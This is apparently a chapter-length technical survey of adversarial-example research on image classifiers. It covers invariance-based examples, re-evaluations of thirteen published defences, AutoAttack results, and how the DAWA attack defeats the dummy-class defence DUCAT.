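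They also tested a certified defence, a network that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had proved in 2019 to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set for all ℓ∞ changes up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically changed digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade ones, it agreed with people on 12%. These two agreement figures mostly reflect the images, because people had relabelled 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a model that never changed its answer would also have scored about 63% and 12%.

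Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of the defence, though they accept that the proof is correct. The certificate guarantees that the network keeps the original label, but at ε = 0.4 that label is often wrong for the altered image. The 87% figure therefore doesn't measure accuracy on what the images show.

### Why the test set doesn't reveal the problem

A model can ignore real changes of class and still do well on MNIST's test images. The digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the in-between images that an attacker makes are missing from both the training and the test data. In such a dataset, a model can rely on features that are hard to change but have little to do with the class. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.4.

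They also construct a task in which the true class is the sign of a feature that equals +½ or −½. A second feature equals +1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the first feature's in the cleaned-up dataset, but hardly more often than chance elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature has almost perfect robust accuracy up to ε = 0.99. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true class, and the classifier's prediction stays the same. With a limit between 0.5 and 0.99, the training objective favours the irrelevant second feature because an attacker can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second.

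### Does this happen on CIFAR-10 at 8/255?

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 40% of the range from black to white, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows about 3%. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues only cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. They suspect excessive invariance in defences designed to resist changes of 32/255, but don't claim this for 8/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats changes of 8/255 as imperceptible and therefore assumes they leave the correct label unchanged.

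Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks inside the norm limit can change what an image shows. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images. The three people then labelled the clean versions and were much more accurate.

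The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In about 280 of these (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. People's average accuracy on the 2,629 difficult images was about 64%. If they got the other 7,371 attacked images right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

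The network's answer changed on these images, often to the same class that people chose, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples. But they support the premise of the trade-off argument. If an image within 8/255 of a horse looks like a dog, a network with perfect robust accuracy would have to classify it as a horse. The 280 images suggest that this affects roughly 3% of the test set, compared with 88% of the handmade MNIST digits at 0.4. The true share could be higher, since AutoAttack is not designed to mislead people. Nobody in the study labelled the 7,371 attacked images on which the network's answer did not change, and any invariance-based examples would be among those. But the estimate relies on only three colleagues' judgements of tiny images.

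*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a bigger study with larger images. Online participants saw each ImageNet picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. Changes with an ℓ2 norm of 30 altered about 90% of their answers when computed on an adversarially trained network, but changes of the same size computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

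The limit of 30 is ten times the one used to train that network, so the experiment doesn't show that labels change within the training limit. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would move every value by about 20/255. People made as many errors as a similar robust network only when the changes were about twice as large, so at these sizes the network was still more often too sensitive than too invariant.

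*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two CIFAR-100 images, each changed by at most 8/255, that a lecture audience misread in the same way as Fort's model. Both took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. The audience had only a few classes to choose from, and Fort is defending his own method. He does show that an earlier attack on it let changes build up over 20 rounds to as much as 160/255. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found strong signs of gradient masking in the same defence, so two images that also fool people are little evidence of how robust it is.

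*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes to an image that leave the model's label unchanged. It notes that nobody seems to have established whether, for natural images, training against small changes helps or harms a model's handling of these large ones.

### Proposed remedies

Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training attack, to discourage networks from learning features that depend on MNIST's tidy layout. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the changed digits, but those trained with large ℓ∞ limits still did worse than an undefended network.

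In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the changed digits. They generated 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean MNIST images, on images attacked by PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and on 100 handmade invariance-based examples.

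| Training | Clean | PGD | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, then changed digits with human labels | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Adversarial, then changed digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0 | 17.4 | 28.0 |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Compared with adversarial training alone, training on both kinds of example at once gains 13 points on the invariance-based examples but loses 10 points under PGD, so the trade-off is smaller but remains. The algorithm gives each changed digit the label of the image it started from, and training on these labels does serious harm. Rauter and colleagues concluded that the algorithm does not label the changed digits correctly. The method therefore needs human labels, which would be expensive for a larger dataset.

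Addepalli and colleagues avoid human labels by using substitutes. They wanted robustness on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where some changes alter the class and others don't. Simply raising the limit in standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 had lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%. Their method starts with small limits and, near the full limit, alternates between two kinds of training step:

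- To produce changes that should keep the class, the inner attack also minimises LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The network trains to give the changed image the same output as the clean one.
- To produce changes that may alter the class, the attack runs without that penalty. The network trains towards a mixture of its outputs on the clean image and on a more strongly changed one, so it may partly change its answer.

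They report better results than earlier methods at norm limits of 8/255 and 16/255. However, both steps use networks in place of human judgement, and the theorem about distance measures implies that no substitute can be perfect unless it already solves the classification task.

Bartoldson and colleagues instead propose changing the test by removing images that the attack has made invalid. This raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Since they looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, the correction could only raise the score. The attack also made those images by following this network's gradients, so a fair comparison with another network would need new human labelling.

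## Thirteen defences re-examined in 2020

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence also designed an adaptive attack to test it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defence they had selected, so they did not pick out their successes afterwards. Because they chose the thirteen by hand, we can't use the results to estimate what share of all published defences would fail.

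*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* weakened all thirteen defences, using only known techniques and keeping to the threat model that each defence claimed. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The paper found that three of the defences had not been tested with an adaptive attack. The other ten had, but often with an attack that had broken an earlier defence and had not been adjusted for the new one.

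The table gives accuracy under attack. Unless noted otherwise, the dataset is CIFAR-10 and the perturbation limit is ℓ∞ with ε at or just below 8/255.

| Defence | Original result | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The odds are odd (a detector) | detects 71.4% of attacks | detects none |
| Generative classifier | above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
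| Sparse Fourier transform (MNIST, ℓ0) | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | median change of 14.8 pixels fools it; about 15 without the defence |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48% | 0% |
| EMPIR (low-precision networks that vote) | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | some attacks fail even with no size limit | all succeed; median ℓ∞ change 46, or 41 without the defence |
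| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9%; 42.5% without the defence |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (a detector) | attacks succeed 8.5% or 32% of the time at ε = 0.1, depending on the loss | 0%, with no attack detected |

Tramèr and colleagues group their methods under six themes, and their general advice is to keep attacks simple:

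1. **Attack the whole defence.** The Fourier defence cleans an image before classifying it. Its inventors had attacked the classifier alone and then cleaned the results. An existing attack worked once it ran through the cleaning step too.
2. **Find the parts that matter.** The generative classifier adds up four terms to score each class, but only one of them varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%, before any attempt to fool the defence's detector.
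3. **Choose an objective that makes the attack easier.** "The odds are odd" flags images whose logits change unusually when noise is added. Instead of just seeking a wrong answer, the new attack copied the logits of an ordinary image from another class, so the result looked normal to the detector.
4. **Use a consistent loss,** one for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.
5. **Try other search methods and settings.** A good loss is no help if the search stops too early or follows useless gradients.
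6. **Use a strong attack inside adversarial training.** Otherwise the network trains on perturbations that are too easy.

In the study's chart, each theme applies to at most seven of the thirteen defences. Three defences changed the training objective, and each failed for a different reason.

### Replacing softmax cross-entropy

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, started from earlier work suggesting that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. They could not add images, so they tried to pack the existing ones more densely in feature space, the space of values that the network computes just before its class scores. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so a network can keep lowering it by pushing features outwards, which spreads them thinly. Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis centre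 loss, is

L(x, y) = ½ ‖z(x) − μ_y‖₂²

where z(x) are the features of image x and μ_y is a centre for class y, fixed before training. All the centres have length 10 and point as far apart as possible. The network gives a new image the class of the nearest centre.

On CIFAR-10, a model trained with this loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, compared with 3.6% for one trained with cross-entropy. Its clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 92.7%. Running PGD for 100 or 200 steps made little difference. A gradient-free attack did no better than PGD, which suggested that the gradients were sound. But the training objective uses only clean images. It pulls their features together without limiting how much a small change to an image can alter its features.

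Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The spacing of the centres explains this. With ten classes, the squared distance between two centres of length 10 is 2 × 10² × (1 + 1/9), or about 222. If the logits are minus the squared distances, an image whose features lie exactly on its own centre gets 0 for the right class and −222 for every other class. A gap that wide makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

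Dividing the logits by a constant, which had been enough to attack distillation, reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The successful attack left out the softmax and minimised

‖z(x + δ) − μ_t‖₂²

for each wrong class t in turn. The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is 2(z − μ_t), which is large when the features are far from the target centre, so the attack has a clear direction from the start. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

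Tramèr and colleagues write that the original test included no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues describe one whose targeted version uses the same distance to the target centre. That version left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The clearest difference is that the later attack tried every wrong class and needed only one success per image. If that explains the later attack's greater success, the original researchers already had the right loss but tried too few target classes.

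### Rewarding diversity in an ensemble

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks, so one perturbation may fool the whole ensemble. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to prevent this by making the networks disagree about the wrong classes. They minimised

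Σ_m CE(f_m(x), y) − α · H(f(x)) − β · log det(MᵀM)

Here f_m(x) are the probabilities from network m, f(x) is their average and H is the entropy of that average, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. Each column of M holds one network's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is the squared volume that these columns span. Suppose two networks classify a cat and the only other classes are dog and bird. If one network gives all its remaining probability to dog and the other gives it all to bird, the columns are at right angles and the determinant is 1. If both favour dog in the same proportion, the determinant is 0.

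The entropy term is necessary because, as Pang and colleagues prove, the best solution without it is the ordinary one, in which every network gives the right class a probability of 1 and leaves none for the other classes. With both terms, they expected that a change pushing one network towards dog would be less likely to push the others the same way. But the objective again uses only clean images, so it controls how the networks divide a little spare probability on those images, and not necessarily how they respond to changed ones.

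The original paper tested the ensemble against many attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.02 it reported 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model, which Tramèr and colleagues found suspicious. They also noted that several of the attacks were close variants of PGD with ten steps of ε/10 each, which limited the search even more than the original test of logit pairing did.

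They needed no new attack loss. At ε = 0.01, these successive changes to the original test were enough:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a heavily changed image that the network already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Most of the drop in accuracy came earlier, from running PGD properly.

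### Asymmetrical adversarial training and consistent losses

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, did train on attacked images. They used one detector per class, and detector h_k learned to accept images of class k and reject attacked images of other classes:

min over θ_k of E over x not in class k [ max over δ in S of L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E over x in class k [ L(h_k(x), 1) ]

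L is the binary cross-entropy, with 1 meaning "accept". The training is asymmetrical because the inner search attacks only images from the other classes. One version of the defence, the integrated classifier, uses an ordinary network to choose a class, then rejects the image if that class's detector gives it a low score. The generative classifier uses only the detectors. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low.

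Tramèr and colleagues expected the defence to survive, with good reason. The detectors were simple and withstood stronger versions of the attack used in training. When an attack without a size limit maximised a detector's score, it produced a recognisable picture of the detector's class, as also happens with adversarially trained classifiers. Yin and colleagues had also replaced their first adaptive attack after noticing that it got stuck.

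The fault was in the replacement. Let z_i be the ordinary network's logits and y the right class. The attack on the integrated classifier maximised

- max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y, while the network still gave the right class;
- max over i ≠ y of h_i, once the network gave a wrong one.

The second expression takes the highest score from any wrong detector, but the defence consults only the detector for the class that the network has chosen. Suppose the picture shows a cat, the network now answers "dog", and the defence accepts the answer if the dog detector scores at least 0. Compare two possible changes to the picture:

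| | Dog detector | Bird detector | Attack loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | −4 | 5 | 5 | rejected |
| Change B | 1 | 0 | 1 | accepted as a dog |

An attack's loss can be higher for a change that does not fool the defence than for one that does. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. Unlike gradient masking, an inconsistent loss can make an attack fail even when its search finds the highest loss.

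Their own attack fixes a wrong class t, maximises z_t − max over i ≠ t of z_i until it reaches a small positive value κ, and then maximises h_t. They ran it for 100 steps against each wrong class and kept the best result. With thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, the integrated classifier's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For the generative classifier, they replaced the logits in the first stage with detector scores, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so these figures are probably close to the true ones, although this has not been proved.

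An attack can break a weak defence without using a consistent loss. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used an inconsistent loss that averaged all three networks' probabilities, and the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. However, if an attack with an inconsistent loss fails, that is poor evidence that the defence is strong.

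### How a defence can undo adversarial training

The generative classifier's 37% accuracy is lower than that of ordinary adversarial training. Two other defences in the study, when combined with adversarial training, also did worse than adversarial training alone.

ME-Net discards random pixels, reconstructs the image and then classifies it. With adversarial training, its reported robust accuracy was about 50%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 32% by averaging the gradient over 40 random choices of pixels at each step. Adversarial training alone gives the same network architecture over 40%. They think ME-Net probably did worse because of the attack used during training. Each step of that attack used the gradient for a single random choice of pixels, which may be a poor guide to the next choice.

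The effect was much stronger with k-winners-take-all. This defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the loss changes in jumps that the gradient at a single point does not capture. Adversarial training had appeared to raise the defence's accuracy under attack from 13.1% to 50.0%. The new attack averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image and reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it.

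In both cases the added defence probably kept the inner attack from finding damaging perturbations, so the network trained on nearly harmless ones. The final test used the same weak attack, so the defence scored well. A comparison with the undefended network would not reveal this problem either, because the combined defence may still be more robust than no defence. Researchers also need to compare it with adversarial training alone, using a strong attack on both.

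### AutoAttack on more than fifty models

Tramèr and colleagues studied each defence by hand. In the same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which uses fixed settings, on models from 35 papers. They used the original models where they could get them and retrained the rest from the published code.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 models without randomness had lower accuracy than their papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its original test had used PGD with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to nine randomised models by averaging over repeated runs. All nine lost accuracy, seven of them by more than 10 points. In all, 20 of the 58 models fell by more than 10 points. Some papers contributed several models, so this is not a count of separate defences.

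These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in per cent:

| Training method | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 26.93 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.04 |
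| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss with adversarial training | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss alone | 31.4 | 0.00 |

The first four rows had the highest reported accuracies in this group. In the re-test, three of those methods were less robust than the original adversarial training they were meant to improve on, so the results changed which ideas seemed worth pursuing. Weak attacks during training may explain the lower robustness, but Croce and Hein did not investigate the causes.

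The ensemble-diversity models also failed. At ε = 0.02, accuracy fell from a reported 30.4% to 0% for the model without adversarial training, and from 34.0% to 1.02% for the model with it. AutoAttack's PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, by itself, reduced the first model's accuracy to 0.18%. The same attack left 89.48% accuracy on the network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss alone, but AutoAttack's PGD on a different loss reduced it to 0%.

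### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Croce and Hein thought part of the problem was that attacks had to be tuned for each defence. Even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines had tested their defences badly, so Croce and Hein wanted a test whose result did not depend on the user's skill.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could test defences comprehensively. Their informal "no-free-lunch theorem" was that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They added that AutoAttack could not be applied directly to many of the defences they studied, such as those that detect adversarial examples. It did cover four, they said, but only partly succeeded on two that their own attacks had broken completely.

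The published figures allow a rough comparison on those four, although the two teams did not always test the same networks:

| Defence | Attack designed by hand | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | under 0.5% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0% (ε = 0.01) | 0% (ε = 0.02) |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.16% | 18.50% |
| ME-Net | 15% | 18.2% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 32% | 26.3% |

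The hand-designed attack has a large advantage only against k-winners-take-all. Croce and Hein lowered their own figure for that defence to 8.0%, on 500 images, by giving Square Attack more queries and restarts. AutoAttack did better than the hand-designed attack against ME-Net with adversarial training, though Croce and Hein had by then adapted AutoAttack to randomised models.

The no-free-lunch argument is correct about the worst case, but it doesn't establish how often a fixed attack will miss faults in the defences people actually propose. Results from the 58 re-tested models suggest that in 2019 and 2020 a fixed attack would have caught many faults before publication. It may catch fewer once designers use the same attack during development. Athalye and colleagues had compared a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, and a test set loses its value if designers have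 tuned their model on it.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated a little more of the process by replacing AutoAttack's fixed combination of attacks with one that a program assembles from AutoAttack's components. Such a program can find a better mixture of known attacks, but it would not identify a loss that uses the wrong detector. Finding that error requires understanding how the defence reaches its decision, and a person had to supply that understanding until language-model agents began to attempt such breaks.

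## Dummy classes: a defence that the standard test could not see through

AutoAttack assumes that a classifier's answer is the class with the highest output. DUCAT (Dummy Classes-based Adversarial Training) breaks that assumption. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the network an extra "dummy" output for every class, trained it to assign attacked images to these outputs, and treated a dummy answer as the class it was paired with. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.74% for ordinary adversarial training, and was also more accurate on clean images. In 2026, an attack designed for DUCAT lowered its accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%.

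### Why attacked images got classes of their own

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Wang and colleagues suspected that this happens because the network must give a clean image and its attacked version the same label. They trained a ResNet-18 with each of four kinds of adversarial training and attacked all four networks with ten steps of PGD. On more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. All four misclassified up to 40% of the attacked images. Images made to attack one network usually caused the other three to fail as well.

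They concluded that requiring a shared label is too strict for such images. The evidence for this is weak, because the four methods are similar and were applied to the same small network, so its limitations may explain all their failures. Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger network failed on only about 26% of the CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, so many of the images in that 40% must be learnable.

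### Two outputs for every class

For K classes, the network has 2K outputs. Class y has its own output and a dummy numbered y + K. In the main experiments, the label of a clean image puts 75% of its weight on the real class and 25% on the dummy, while the label of an attacked image puts all its weight on the dummy. With ordinary PGD as the inner attack, training minimises the average of

½ · [ −0.75 log p_y(x) − 0.25 log p_{y+K}(x) ] + ½ · [ −log p_{y+K}(x′) ]

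where x′ is the attacked version of image x and the probabilities p cover all 2K outputs. On CIFAR-10, training switches to this objective at epoch 105 of 130, after ordinary adversarial training. At test time, the defence takes the highest of the 2K outputs and, if it is a dummy, subtracts K from its number.

The dummy is meant to be the easiest class for an attack to push an image towards. The last term penalises every other answer, including other real classes, but only on images that the inner attack finds. If the easiest way to lower the true class's score leads to its dummy, the inner attack will mostly find images pushed towards the dummy. The network is then rarely trained on changes that move its answer from cat to dog.

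An early version of the defence put all the label weight on the real class for clean images and all of it on the dummy class for attacked ones. Its accuracy was very high under ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, but collapsed under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the training attack and softened the labels. Even then, starting the new objective five epochs earlier produced a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under the two attacks. The final settings do well under AutoAttack, but if AutoAttack results guided their choice, this may be partly because AutoAttack misses some attacks that would succeed.

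### The original evaluation

Wang and colleagues added dummy classes to four training methods on three datasets, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 in the main tests. On ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all twelve cases, though often by less than two points. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, where clean accuracy also rose from 82.92% to 88.81%, while TRADES gained almost nothing.

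The advantage persisted at larger limits. At 32/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.74% with dummy classes and 0.39% without. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as better generalisation to unfamiliar attacks. It could also mean that a larger limit let the attacks push images further into the dummy class.

They did consider an attacker who tries to avoid the dummies. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and ran ten steps of PGD towards it:

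| Ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 | Without dummy classes | With dummy classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 51.81 | 65.10 |
| Towards a random real class | 73.02 | 70.23 |
| Towards a random dummy class | – | 70.77 |

They pointed out that the targeted attacks were weaker than the untargeted one, so an attacker would gain nothing by switching. That is true of these attacks, but a 13-point lead became a deficit of nearly three under the targeted attacks, which suggests that the lead depended on the direction the untargeted attack took. A single random target with ten steps is also a much easier test than trying every wrong class, as Tramèr and colleagues had done against the Max-Mahalanobis loss.

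### How an attack ends up in the dummy class

Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and the picture shows a cat. The table gives made-up logits for the original picture and for two permitted altered versions of it. An ordinary untargeted attack tries to raise the loss, which is the cross-entropy on the "cat" output.

| | Cat | Dog | Cat dummy | Dog dummy | Loss on "cat" | Defence's answer |
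|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | cat |
| Change A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5.03 | cat |
| Change B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.44 | dog |

Change A has a much higher loss than change B, and "cat" is no longer the highest output, so an attack that checks only the raw outputs counts A as a success. But A fails, because the defence then converts the dummy back to "cat". Change B fools the defence, but an attack that maximises this loss will choose A over B. The loss is therefore inconsistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, and more steps or restarts would only find more changes like A.

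Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, identified this mismatch as the reason why AutoAttack overestimates the defence. They replaced the usual success condition, that some output exceeds the true class's, with one that matches the defence's decision rule:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of z_i < 0

In words, some output outside the true pair must exceed both outputs in it. In the table, the left-hand side is 4 for the original picture, still 4 after change A, and −1 after change B.

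### The weighted loss

To satisfy this condition, an attack must lower two outputs. Lowering only the larger one would follow the condition literally, but the attack could then keep switching between them. DAWA works on both at once and maximises

α · CE(z/g, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/g, y + K)

with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K})))

CE(z/g, y) is the cross-entropy for label y after dividing all the logits by g, the gap between the two highest logits. This division, taken from an earlier attack called MIFPE, keeps the gradient from vanishing when the gap is wide. The weight α is close to 1 when the real class scores much higher than its dummy and close to 0 when the dummy scores much higher, so the attack concentrates on whichever of the two scores higher. The attack treats α and g as constants when it computes the gradient.

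With c = 2, this loss is 0.63 for change A and 1.56 for change B, so it now favours the change that fools the defence. Yu and colleagues found that setting c to about 2 worked best against DUCAT with ordinary adversarial training. At c = 100, where α is almost always 0 or 1, the attack was weaker.

The basic version starts from a random point and takes up to 100 steps, with momentum and a step size that shrinks along a cosine curve. Before each step, it checks the true success condition and stops if it is met. A 1,000-step version also targets particular wrong classes by raising the outputs of a chosen class and its dummy.

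On CIFAR-10, the 100-step version reduced the accuracy of DUCAT with ordinary adversarial training to 32.01%, and the 1,000-step version to 29.52%. Within three steps, the basic attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack uses about 4,900. The dummy term makes a large difference. MIFPE uses the same rescaled cross-entropy on the true class alone, and when Yu and colleagues ran it with the same number of steps, momentum and step sizes, it left 65.14% accuracy, twice what DAWA left.

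### Two sets of numbers for one defence

The DAWA paper gives different figures for what it labels as the same defence, dataset and limit:

| Attack | Main results table | Opening chart |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 62.71 | 60.64 |
| MIFPE, 100 steps | 65.14 | 63.10 |
| AutoAttack | 58.61 | 56.80 |
| DAWA, 100 steps | 32.01 | 35.60 |
| DAWA, 1,000 steps | 29.52 | 26.42 |

The abstract's drop from 58.61% to 29.52% comes from the main table and refers to ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training plus DUCAT. The chart's values differ, and Yu and colleagues don't explain why. The chart's values may come from a different trained copy of the network. The main table's figures for clean images, PGD and AutoAttack match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place for all six combinations of method and dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged theirs over three training runs, so Yu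 and colleagues probably copied them instead of measuring them again. If so, the drop of 29.09 points compares an average over three networks with an attack on what may be a single one. The drop is 30.38 points in the chart, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which set is right.

### Less robust than plain adversarial training

As with ME-Net, the defence is best compared with the same network and training method without it. The table combines both papers' results for ResNet-18. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently. Consistency training adds a penalty when two altered copies of an image get different outputs after an attack.

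| Dataset and method | Clean, without → with dummies | AutoAttack, without dummies | AutoAttack, with dummies | DAWA (1,000 steps), with dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | 82.92 → 88.81 | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93 → 80.65 | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 83.42 → 89.51 | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial training | 56.56 → 70.71 | 25.02 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
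| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.83 → 56.73 | 25.00 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 58.53 → 72.29 | 25.39 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

Adding dummy classes made the network less robust in all six cases, by between 7 and 17 points. The comparison uses different attacks on the two kinds of network, but this is unlikely to change the result. AutoAttack can't be diverted into a dummy class when the network has none, and better attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures for such networks only slightly. Yu and colleagues did not test the TRADES version.

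The gain in clean accuracy is real, because measuring it doesn't involve an attack. DUCAT moves the network to a different point on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, apparently a poor one. Among the earlier ResNet-18 results that Wang and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, one method had 88.30% clean accuracy and 46.60% under AutoAttack, and another had 88.31% and 44.32%. Both come within about half a point of DUCAT's clean accuracy and are far more robust, if their reported figures are correct.

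### May the attacker know the decision rule?

Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to DAWA, though their paper contains a possible objection. Its threat model gives the attacker the network's weights but not the final step that turns dummies back into real classes. They argue that this step is not part of the network's computation and that a defender could pair the dummies with the classes in any order. Under this threat model, DAWA uses knowledge that the attacker isn't supposed to have.

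This is a weak basis for a security claim. A white-box attacker is usually assumed to know the details of the defence, and the conversion rule is the central detail here. The pairing would also be hard to keep secret. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million pairings, but training puts a quarter of each clean image's label on the matching dummy class. An attacker with the weights could run a few clean cat pictures through the network and see which dummy output rises. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could infer the pairs by querying the model.

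A similar defence had already shown how much this assumption matters. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, also doubled the classes, and scored each class by the higher of its two outputs. They warned that an untargeted attack can drift into the paired class, and so made their training examples with attacks aimed at random other classes. They then ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with three levels of knowledge, using a WideResNet-34-10:

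| What the attacker uses | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| The weights only | 50.31 |
| The weights and a guess at the decision rule | 47.82 |
| The weights and the exact decision rule | 40.08 |

Levi and Kontorovich called the third attacker the least realistic but used its result as their main figure. They acknowledged that their defence was less robust than plain adversarial training, which had 51.52% robust accuracy. They aimed for high clean accuracy and reached 95.01%, compared with 85.10% for plain adversarial training.

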